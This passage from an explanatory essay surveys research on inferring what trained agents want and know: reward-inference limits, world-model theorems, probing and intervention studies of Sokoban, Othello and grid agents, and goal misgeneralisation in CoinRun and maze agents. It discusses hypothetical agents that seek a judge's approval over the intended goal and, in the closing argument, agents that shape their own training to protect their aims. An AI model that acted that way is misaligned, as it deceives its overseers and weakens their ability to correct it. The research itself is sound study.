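More environments don't help, because each pair can account for whatever the agent does in them. Preferring the simplest pair doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits the behaviour is enough to compute the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself. "Nothing matters" and "each observed action is good in itself" need only a program for the policy plus a line or two, so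 they are about as simple as a fitting pair can be. The agent that wants the cup elsewhere and always chooses badly is as simple as the sensible one, because their programs differ only by two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that, for people, the sensible pair is more complicated than the degenerate ones because it would have to specify every human bias, including why an irrelevant number seems to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They present this as a conjecture, and it is less convincing for a competent cup-fetching agent. The shortest program for such an agent's policy may well be one that works out how to get the cup to the speaker. But the "nothing matters" pair can use the same program, so the two pairs are about equally simple, and simplicity still doesn't favour the sensible one.

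"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that inferring an aim requires assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which observation can't supply. People constantly make such assumptions about one another, and largely agree on them. Even a weak assumption, such as that an agent gets what it wants more often than chance would allow, rules out the possibility that the agent always chooses badly.

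Failures are harder to interpret. For about eight hours, the Minecraft team did not attack the crystals that kept healing the dragon. Someone who saw only the players' movements could conclude either that they were planning badly or that they weren't trying to kill the dragon. Because we know their instructions, we conclude that they planned badly.

### Recovering a model of the world from choices

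In the throwing experiment, we knew the probabilities and used the agent's choices to find its reward. We can also do the reverse, choosing the agent's goal and using its choices to find the probabilities. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *General agents contain world models* to prove a version of the claim that success requires a model.

The term "world model" is still ambiguous, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes, and people apply it to anything from video generators to learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. According to them, the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970) shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good controller always responds to the same state in the same way. A controller that takes the same action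 in every state would meet that condition, yet people often quote the theorem as showing that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it.

Their own theorem assumes a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other and always sees the full state, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent doesn't act at random, and it accepts instructions. An instruction can be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between sequences, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every instruction up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

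Suppose we want to know how often a grasp succeeds. We tell the agent to try ten times, and to do one of two things. It can turn left first and then have at most r of the grasps succeed, or turn right first and then have more than r succeed. The agent can't control its luck, so it should turn towards the likelier outcome. If the true success rate is 0.8, the probabilities are as follows:

| r | At most r succeed | More than r succeed | Best first move |
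|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | Right |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 | Right |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 | Left |

If we repeat the instruction with every r from 0 to 10, the agent switches from right to left at 8, which suggests a success rate of about 8 in 10. We need only its first move each time, so we can estimate this without seeing it grasp anything. The estimate is less precise for a less competent agent. With δ = 0.1 the agent must still switch at 8, but with δ = 0.5 it could switch at 8 or 9.

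In general, the error in the estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

where P is the true probability. If P is 0.8, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within 0.06 of the truth. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the same agent's error could be almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be this competent without having learned about rare accidents.

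Whether an agent needs a model also depends on how far ahead its goals reach. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals for the very next step without having a model at all. To get the cup in hand at the next step, it has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely.

### How far the theorem reaches

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that act partly at random. For the latter, δ must be below 0.5. An agent that chose between left and right by tossing a coin would succeed half the time, which is always at least half the best possible rate, but its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that the agent only needs to be competent at a much smaller set of goals than the full set of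 a given depth.

An agent needs more knowledge to do well when its environment changes. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) summarises a 2024 result by Richens and Everitt that an agent which does well across a whole family of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model. In the driving example, if the dashboard light and the brakes always go together, a driver can pursue any goal in that car without knowing which causes the other, but will need to know when the bulb fails.

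Real agents fall well short of the theorem's conditions. SIMA 2 never completed 24 of the 50 kinds of Minecraft task in its test, and an agent that fails completely at a feasible goal breaks the competence condition for any δ below 1. The theorem then guarantees nothing, but its method may still work. Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed some goals completely at every depth, but the recovered model was still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

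Succeeding at many different tasks can require a model, but only if the tasks include long sequences whose odds the agent must weigh correctly. The proof does not apply to an agent that only fetches cups, even in a hundred different rooms.

### The lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold an hour's conversation without any intelligence. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of that length. After each message, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. Block argued that the only intelligence the machine shows is its programmers', so whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour.

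A cup-fetching version of the table would list an action for every combination of instruction and possible history. If every action listed is the best one, the table meets the conditions that Richens and colleagues set, and their method works on it because it uses only the agent's choices. The entries for the grasping instructions switch from right to left at 8, so we conclude that grasps succeed about 80 per cent of the time. But the table doesn't contain the figure 0.8, and the machine never calculates with it.

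The table's behaviour encodes a model in the sense that someone who sees all its choices can reconstruct one. But the table contains no explicit model and doesn't use one to choose its actions. Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model. It doesn't show that the agent plans with the model, or what the agent knows.

The same goes for aims. Inverse reinforcement learning would infer that the table has a reward for having cups beside the speaker, although the table doesn't rank outcomes. The table is in effect an example of Armstrong and Mindermann's "nothing matters" pair, since it follows the same policy whatever the reward.

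No trained agent can be such a table, because the table would be too big. A two-minute episode in the DeepMind playroom has 1,800 steps. Even if the agent could see only two different pictures, there would be 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible histories, a number with 542 digits. The main Playhouse agent had 71 million weights, so it must compress what it has learned. This limit on size doesn't show whether the agent stores facts about the world and works out what follows from them, or uses a large collection of shortcuts, like the driver that brakes when the light is on.

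Behaviour can provide some evidence about whether an agent stores an estimate of its chance of a successful grasp in one place or has a separate shortcut for each task. Suppose somebody greases the cup, and after three slips the agent changes how it goes about many tasks, including some it never practised with a slippery cup. An agent with a single estimate would need to update only that, whereas an agent with separate shortcuts would have to change them all. A full lookup table could produce the same behaviour, since it has rows for what to do after three slips, but a network of limited size is unlikely to do it that way. Confirming that the network has a single estimate would mean finding it inside the network and changing it.

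An agent's choices can also reveal too little about what it knows. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss an agent's knowledge when the agent has an accurate model but plans badly with it.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system really has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour reliably, and in many situations, by taking what he called the *intentional stance*. Instead of reasoning from the system's physics or design, we work out what it ought to believe, given what it has been able to observe, and what it ought to want. We then predict that it will do the rational thing. The beliefs and desires needn't be written down anywhere inside the system. One of Dennett's examples is a programmer's remark that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This isn't written in any line of the program,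 but the remark is true and useful to an opponent.

Theorems such as Leonard Savage's show that agents whose choices meet certain conditions behave as if they had beliefs and were maximising some utility. Richens and colleagues point out that it may be possible to fit a world model and a utility even to an agent that acts completely at random. Dennett's test is stricter, and such an agent would have no beliefs under it, because crediting the agent with beliefs does not help us predict its next move.

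By this test, an agent that reliably fetches cups wants to fetch them, and so does the lookup table. Anyone who shares Block's intuition will take that as a reason to reject the test. A defender can reply that the table could never exist, and that any real system whose behaviour this stance predicts so well must be doing something cleverer than looking up answers. That reply is fair, but a large enough set of shortcuts would also pass the test wherever the shortcuts work.

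The intentional stance also assumes from the start that the agent is rational, which Armstrong and Mindermann say observation can't establish. The agent that wants the cup elsewhere and always chooses the worst action for that aim is exactly as predictable as the sensible one. Dennett accepted that two such descriptions might fit equally well, with no further fact to decide between them. This hardly matters in a familiar house, where "it wants to bring me the cup" predicts the agent's next move about as well as any description could. But in a house where the agent can no longer reach the speaker, it may act differently depending on whether it wants the cup near them or only off the shelf, and its behaviour in the old house doesn't show which it wants.

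## What is found inside trained agents

A lookup table and a network that keeps track of the cup could make the same choices, so the theorem that capable agents contain world models can't be used to tell them apart. Researchers instead look inside the network for a *representation*, a pattern in its internal activity that carries information about something and that the network uses to choose actions.

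### Probes, controls and interventions

Good evidence for a representation takes three steps:

1. A probe, the small classifier introduced earlier, reads the information from the network's activity.
2. A control shows that the probe did not work out the answer by itself.
3. An intervention changes the activity, and the agent's behaviour changes as predicted.

The simplest probe is linear. If g is the list of numbers that makes up the network's activity, the probe has a list of weights wₖ for each possible answer k, and it chooses the answer with the highest score:

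scoreₖ = wₖ · g

Suppose the activity is two numbers, (1, 0.5), and the weights are (2, −1) for "the cup is on the left" and (−1, 1) for "the cup is on the right". The scores are 1.5 and −0.5, so the probe's output is "left". The same weights can be used to intervene: adding the weights for "right" to the activity gives (0, 1.5), which changes the scores to −1.5 and 1.5. If the agent now turns right, although the cup is still on its left, the network was using this pattern to steer.

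A successful probe is weak evidence by itself. A picture's pixels determine where the cup is, so a large enough probe could find it from the pixels alone. Researchers therefore keep the probe small and try the same kind of probe on the raw input or on an untrained network with random weights. If the probe does much worse in those tests, the trained network must have done most of the processing needed to locate the cup.

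Even then, the network may not use the information the probe reads. Its activity might still carry the colour of the wallpaper, for instance, because no later step removed it. Only an intervention can show whether the network uses the information. The intervention needs a control too, usually a random change of similar size, because any large enough disturbance will change what an agent does.

### A Sokoban player trained on reward

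Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, took all three steps with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

Planning programs normally have a model of the game and a procedure for searching through possible moves, but this network's designers gave it neither. It has three layers, each an 8 by 8 grid like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. Each layer updates a square's numbers mainly from those of the neighbouring squares. Before each move, the network goes through all three layers three times, and each pass is called a "tick". It was trained by reinforcement learning over 250 million moves, with a reward of 10 for finishing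 a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target and −0.01 for every step. It then solved 97.3 per cent of levels it had not seen.

The researchers guessed that, if the network planned, it would do so square by square. They trained probes to answer two questions about each square:

- From which direction will the agent next step onto it, if ever?
- In which direction will the agent next push a box off it, if ever?

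Both questions are about the future, so the researchers could find the right answers only by letting the agent finish the level. The answer for most squares is "never", and a probe that always said so would usually be right. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of squares marked "up" that really are "up") and recall (the share of "up" squares that the probe finds):

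F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Averaging over the five possible answers gives the following scores, where 1 is perfect:

| What the probe receives | Agent's steps | Box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the board itself | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| One square of the network's second layer | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Nine squares of the board itself | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Nine squares of the network's second layer | 0.89 | 0.95 |

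A one-square probe has only 160 weights and fails to predict the pushes from the board alone, though a large network could work them out, as the agent's own does. Adding the neighbouring squares helps a lot when the probe is applied to the board but very little when it is applied to the agent's network, so the network must store most of the answer for each square at that square.

The researchers also tested whether the agent plans by storing a list of moves such as "left, left, up". Probes trained to predict the agent's move a given number of steps ahead did only slightly better when given the activity of a whole layer of the network than when given the board. The agent therefore seems to store its plan as a map of arrows rather than a list of moves.

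### How the plan forms

Drawing the probe's outputs as arrows on the board shows the plan changing from tick to tick. In one level, the shortest route for a box runs down through a corridor to the middle target, and at the first tick the arrows follow it. But a box in the corridor would block the agent's way to the side it has to push from next. Over the following ticks, the arrows switch to a longer route that works. In other levels, the network changes which box goes to which target when two routes conflict.

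The arrows grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often along several routes at once. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard method that saves work by searching from both ends until the two searches meet. If each push has three options, searching ten pushes ahead means examining 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences, whereas two searches of five pushes examine 2 × 3⁵ = 486. The evidence comes from examples in levels that the researchers designed to make plans easy to see, so it shows that the network can work this way but not how often it does.

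If the network is searching, extra time should help. The researchers made the agent stand still for its first five moves, which gave it 15 more ticks. Averaged over 1,000 levels, the arrows matched the agent's later behaviour more closely as the ticks passed. But the score compares the arrows with what the agent went on to do, so the closer match could simply mean that the network was settling on a plan, good or bad.

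The plans also got better, as tests on 200 specially designed levels show. In these levels, one box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns an immediate reward of 1 but permanently blocks the corridor. The agent solved none of these levels without thinking time and the vast majority with it.

### Changing the plan

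For the interventions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the network's activity at squares along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table shows the percentage of successes in 200 levels of each type, with random vectors of similar size as the control:

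| Layer changed | Agent's path | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The controls matter here because random changes often diverted the agent too. Their effect on the agent's path varied greatly from one random vector to another, so some vectors must have worked much of the time. The intervention was also less successful without its "never" part, especially for the agent's path. Some of the effect therefore comes from steering the agent away from the short route, not from giving it a new plan.

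The corridor levels provide a better test, because there the intervention has to improve the agent's play, which a random disturbance is unlikely to do. When the researchers added arrows for stepping into the corridor or for pushing the first box out of the way, the agent solved levels that it otherwise always failed without thinking time. In the second layer, adding the arrow for the agent was highly successful, but adding the one for the box did no better than a random change.

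Together these results are strong evidence that this network plans, in the sense that it forms a plan, revises it when it would fail, and acts on it. Its design probably helped, since its layers match the board and it can go over a position several times before moving. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network with a different design, but leave open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan.

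### AI researchers set the same problem

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave the Sokoban problem to Station, a system in which six language-model agents run experiments, write papers and read one another's work. They gave the agents a trained network and asked whether it forms internal plans, but withheld the published results and internet access. Du and Chung had divided the original paper's results into 11 findings, and they counted how many appeared, with evidence, in Station's final reports.

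Station recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings (76 per cent) over three runs. It was best at finding what probes could read, and weaker at working out how plans form and at changing them. It missed the bidirectional planning. Two other AI research systems recovered between 6 and 19 per cent of the findings, mostly because they chose unsuitable things to probe for at the start. Station recovered only 58 per cent without two mechanisms that kept its agents from changing direction too soon. The loss was especially large for interventions, which build on earlier probing results.

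This gives some independent support to the probing results, but less than a new team of human researchers would. Stephen Chung is an author of both papers, and the score measures agreement with the first. The language models are also newer than the original paper and may have learned about it in training. But memory alone can't explain Station's score, since the other systems used the same models and did far worse.

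### Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT was trained purely by imitation. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. It was given 20 million games, each written as a list of the squares played, but was not given the board or the rules. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The players chose legal moves at random, so the training was behavioural cloning of a demonstrator with no strategy.

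The move the model rated most likely was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. To check whether the model had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. On games with that opening, the copy's error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

The researchers then probed for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong for the trained network, not much better than the figure of about 27 per cent for an untrained one. A probe with one extra layer cut the error to 1.7 per cent for the trained network, but only to 25 per cent or more for the untrained one. This suggested that the trained network encoded the board in some complicated way.

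Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the encoding was simple but earlier probes had used the wrong labels. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. Suppose some number in the network is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A black disc gives +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, so no fixed weight on that number can reveal the colour. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" or "empty" classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly. A failed probe may therefore only show that the researchers chose the wrong labels.

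Both groups also intervened on the network's activity. Li and colleagues altered it until the probe's output changed for one square, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted both missed legal moves and included illegal ones as errors. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The average was even lower, 0.06, for boards that no legal game could produce, so the intervention can't have worked by switching the network to a different game it had memorized. Nanda and colleagues got 0.10 errors by simply adding the probe's weights to the activity, as in the cup example.

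### One board or many local rules

Changing a single disc alters the network's predictions for all the moves that depend on it, as we would expect from one shared record of the board. But this doesn't show how the network computes the board. Nanda and colleagues explain that Othello-GPT can't keep one board and update it after every move, as a person would, because a game has up to 60 moves and the network has only eight layers for carrying out successive steps.

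The network seems to rely on many local rules instead. One neuron in the second layer responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It then pushes the record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", because the other player moves next. This rule applies only to those squares, so other neurons have to handle the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The rule is sometimes wrong, for example when the disc on B4 or C4 still belongs to the player about to move, and later layers have to correct the error. In the second half of the network, hundreds of neurons each detect arrangements of discs that make one particular move legal.

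From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer of OthelloGPT than the complete board. When few squares are empty, the network may be able to tell that a move is legal without knowing the whole position. Yet altering its internal representation of the board still worked late in the game, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network appears to use the board as well. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) still describes the network's work as two steps, first updating the board and then using it to find legal moves.

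In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that all seven learned very similar features of the board. They consider this much stronger evidence that such models learn the board. This similarity makes the result unlikely to be an accident of one network, but all seven could compute the same board from local rules.

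*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes tests by Vafa and colleagues on a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. The model could predict a move after one sequence and reject it after another that led to the same board. When the testers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The version trained on random games didn't have these problems. Li and colleagues' earlier results are consistent with this: their best probe for the championship version misread 9.4 per cent of squares, or about six on a full board. Championship players reach far fewer kinds of position than random ones do, so the rules a model learns from their games may fail in other positions.

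Even the version trained on random games gives some probability to illegal moves. Cao and colleagues found that the total rises during the game, to 7.1 per cent at move 58. Using probes, they could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and identify whether an illegal move was on an occupied square, trapped nothing or was out of turn. They leave it to later work to test whether changing the patterns these probes detect would make the network break a chosen rule.

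So there is good evidence that Othello-GPT has one record of the board, uses it, and fills it in by applying many local rules. The two sides of the dispute are mostly describing different stages of this process.

### A language model on a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's openly available model GPT-OSS-20B as it moved to a goal square on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15. Before each move, the model received the whole grid as text and reasoned in writing.

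A probe used the model's activity just before this reasoning began to classify squares, given their coordinates, as holding the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. It was right about 70 per cent of the time, and 75.7 per cent at best, compared with 39 per cent for a linear probe on the same grids. The decoded map was blurred, because the probe found the goal and the agent on most grids but also marked several squares around them. Its best estimates of their positions were less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids. These figures are harder to interpret than the Sokoban ones because the more powerful probe had 1,024 units in its middle layer and could do some calculation of its own.

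The researchers used other probes to read the next ten moves from the model's activity. Before the reasoning, the best of them got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time and the first five all right 7.3 per cent of the time. Random guessing would give 25 and 0.1 per cent. But routes on a grid often continue in a straight line, so guessing the same direction five times would probably beat 0.1 per cent too. After the reasoning, accuracy on the first move rose to 66.5 per cent, while accuracy on the map fell from 75 to 60 per cent. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the layout of the grid towards the next move. By then the model is almost certain of that move, which would help explain why a probe can often read it.

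An agent with a faulty map could make mistakes that are sensible according to the map. To test this, the researchers compared the model's moves with the best moves on the real grid and on the decoded map:

| Grid size | Best on the real grid | Best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% |

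The model's moves fit the real grid slightly better than its supposed map (86.9 versus 82.5 per cent on average). If the model acted on the map, we would expect the reverse, unless the probe decodes the map inaccurately.

Arghal and colleagues put more weight on the mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were right on the decoded map. Some of these matches would happen by chance, because on an open grid two of the four directions often lead towards the goal equally well. The share was 88.4 per cent on fairly open grids and 37.4 per cent in mazes, where usually only one direction is right. Chance would also produce a higher share on open grids than in mazes.

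The researchers also allowed for the blur in the decoded maps by counting a move as right if it was best for any of several likely positions of the agent and goal. The model's moves then fit the decoded maps better than they fit the real grid. But considering more positions makes more moves count as right, whatever the model is doing. A fair comparison would give the real grid the same leeway by accepting moves that are best from a square or two away.

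The interventions mostly failed. The researchers copied in activity from another run, in which the agent or goal was somewhere else. Copying it into a single layer, at the places where the probe had read the map, had no effect. The model's moves changed only when the researchers replaced every layer at once, and then only in the text of the grid or just before the answer. Replacing every layer in the text of the grid is much like showing the model a different grid. The study therefore shows that the model contains information about the grid and the coming moves, but not that the model uses the map the probe decoded.

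When a grid contained a useless key, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from its training text, rather than from the task, that keys matter in games.

### What imitation and reward leave inside

Othello-GPT, which was trained by imitation, has a representation of the current board, while the Sokoban network, which was trained by reward, has a plan for future moves. Differences between the tasks could explain this as well as the difference in training. Othello-GPT is never given the board, so it has to work it out, and it has no use for a plan because the players it copied had none. The Sokoban network receives the board at every step, but its reward depends on pushes many moves ahead.

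Other cases suggest that what a network represents depends on what its training signal requires. In the championship version of Othello-GPT, predictions depended on many squares irrelevant to whether a move was legal, presumably because good players consider them. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the network in the chess program Leela represents future moves, and that its choice of move depends on them in some positions. Leela's network learns largely by predicting the moves that a search program chose, so copying a demonstrator who plans can apparently also teach a network to look ahead. In ForageWorld, as described earlier, a probe could read the agent's position only when the researchers had also trained the network to predict it.

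None of these studies isolates the effect of the training method, because the networks also differ in their design, their task and what the researchers probed for. Studying a language model such as GPT-OSS-20B wouldn't isolate it either, since the model learned from both imitation and reward. Researchers could test the effect directly by recording the trained Sokoban agent's games, training an identical network to copy its moves, and probing the copy for arrows. If the arrows were there and changing them redirected the copy, imitation would have been enough to produce a plan. If the copy played nearly as well without them, it would have found another way to choose the same moves.

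The same test would be harder for an agent trained by demonstration and then approval to fetch cups in a virtual house. Every network described here works on a small grid, so researchers can list the facts to probe for, square by square. In a house seen through a camera, they would first have to guess how the network divides up the room. A wrong guess can easily hide a representation that is there, as the work on Othello-GPT showed.

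## Which goal the agent has learned

Suppose a developer trains an agent to bring cups, and the speaker happens to sit at the kitchen table in every training episode. A judge watches each attempt and approves when the cup ends up beside the speaker. An agent that reliably delivers the cup could have learned any of three goals. It may aim to get the cup to the speaker, as the developer intended. It may aim to get the cup to the table, where the speaker always sat during training. Or it may aim to get the judge's approval, and deliver cups only for that reason.

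In the training kitchen, all three goals lead to the same key presses. They come apart elsewhere:

| Goal | The speaker moves to the sofa | The speaker moves to the sofa, but the agent believes the judge approves of cups on the table |
|---|---|---|
| Cup beside the speaker | Sofa | Sofa |
| Cup on the table | Table | Table |
| Approval | Sofa, if the agent expects the judge to approve | Table |

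Moving the speaker can expose an agent that aims for the table, but it can't distinguish an agent that wants approval from one with the intended goal. Distinguishing those two requires changing what the agent believes the judge approves of while keeping the speaker's wishes the same. If there is no judge, wanting approval doesn't imply any particular behavior.

### The coin at the end of the level

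An agent with the table goal would show goal misgeneralisation, meaning that in new situations it would competently pursue a goal that matched the intended one only during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) deliberately produced this behaviour in CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, and nothing else earns a reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, against a wall. The researchers then put it in random places the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

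An agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them, so collecting some doesn't show that an agent wants coins and is bad at reaching them. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 200 million time steps. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The researchers think this small lead may come only from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck.

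The agent could not have learned from reward which goal was intended, because "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward in every training level. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent in such cases to learn the unintended goal if that goal depends on simpler features or gives the agent more frequent feedback. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who care about food and love.

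When the coin was in a random place in 2 per cent of training levels, the agent went for it far more reliably. If an agent that runs right meets about half of these coins by chance, it loses an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.1 per level by ignoring them, or 1 per cent of the available reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough to make the agent find it anywhere in the level.

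Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, the agent later went to that corner and ignored cheese elsewhere. Fixing this took more variety than in the earlier experiment. The agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large region near the corner.

Features other than location can also mislead an agent. One agent, trained to go to a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Another earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was always worthwhile. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although this only delayed its reward.

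To call such behaviour pursuit of the wrong goal, we need a reason to think it is pursuit at all. Langosco and colleagues propose comparing two explanations of the agent's moves. One is that it follows some arbitrary policy, and the other is that it pursues some reward. Suppose a mouse reaches a fork in each of ten mazes, with cheese one way and the corner the other, and heads for the corner every time. If every sequence of ten choices is equally likely, this one has a probability of 1/1,024, or about 0.001. Now suppose the mouse pursues either the cheese or the corner, with even odds, and chooses correctly for its goal 90 per cent of the time. The probability becomes

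½ × 0.9¹⁰ + ½ × 0.1¹⁰ = 0.17

Pursuit explains the choices about 180 times better, and the odds that the goal is the corner are 9¹⁰, or 3.5 billion, to one. But we had to supply the list of possible goals. If the list had also included "the nearest tall wall", these ten mazes might not have been enough to tell which goal the agent had learned, again because different goals can produce the same behaviour. For CoinRun, the researchers ran further tests, which favoured "move right" over "move to the wall".

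Even then, the agent may not have a single goal. The CoinRun agent had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated the return during training. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic had learned to value a location, while the actor had learned to move in a particular direction.

### A network torn between cheese and corner

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside one of the maze agents, a mouse controlled by a network with 3.5 million weights. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right. Afterwards, the researchers put the cheese anywhere in the maze, and the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner.

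They collected about 5,000 mazes containing a square where the mouse had to choose between the two. It reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. A statistical model using three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese":

- the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the deciding square to the cheese
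- the number of steps from the deciding square to the cheese

The straight-line distance to the cheese still mattered after controlling for the number of steps needed to reach it. The mouse therefore seems more attracted to cheese just behind a wall than the length of the walk alone would predict.

To find out how the network tracks the cheese, the researchers examined a layer about halfway through it. This layer has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that corresponds to the maze. The researchers looked at pictures of the channels and found 11 with high values where the cheese was.

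They then ran the network on one maze while replacing the values in those 11 channels with values from another maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Across 200 mazes, these values changed the most likely move at the deciding square 11 per cent of the time, so the channels must carry a little other information. Values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the move 40 per cent of the time. We shouldn't expect a figure near 100 per cent, because the route to the new position often begins with the same move, and the mouse sometimes ignores the cheese.

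The researchers could also redirect the mouse by changing a single number. When they set one value in channel 55 to +5.5, at a point corresponding to an empty part of the maze, the mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese. Points further from the route to the top-right corner were harder to send the mouse to.

To measure this, the researchers removed the cheese and calculated the probability that the mouse would go straight to a chosen square, averaged per step so that long and short routes were comparable. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Over a ten-step route, that difference would double the mouse's chance of making no wrong moves, from 1.3 to 2.6 per cent. Putting real cheese on the square worked even better, so other parts of the network must track cheese too.

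These edits are much better evidence of a goal than the mouse's behaviour alone. The network has a record of where the cheese is, and changing that record changes where the mouse goes. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the circumstances determine which one it pursues. One could also say that it has a single, odd goal, which is to reach any cheese that looks close and otherwise go to the corner. As far as I can see, the edits don't favour either description.

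### The argument that reward does not become the goal

The mouse could hardly have aimed at reward itself. Its only input was a picture of the maze, and the reward was a number that went to the training program. Alex Turner, who also worked on the maze network, argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that we shouldn't expect much more capable agents to aim at it either. The essay calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. Applied to the cup agent, the argument goes like this:

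1. Reward changes the weights. In the simplest methods, the training program applies θ ← θ + αG∇log π(a | s) after action a in situation s, where G is the return. G only determines how far the weights move, and the network need never receive it.
2. The change strengthens whatever processing in the network led to the rewarded action, such as turning towards a cup on the left.
3. An aim can gain strength in this way only if it already influences what the agent does. To end up aiming at reward, the agent would first have to think about reward, act on the thought and do well as a result.
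4. Simpler processing about cups and people earns the reward long before that happens. Once it does, thinking about reward has little to add.
5. An agent that already cares about delivering cups, and understands how training works, has a reason not to try chasing reward. Doing so would change what it cares about, and fewer cups would reach anybody.

If this is right, training gives an agent aims about the things that led to reward. Those things can be the intended goal or a feature that accompanied it, so the argument doesn't make the CoinRun result less worrying.

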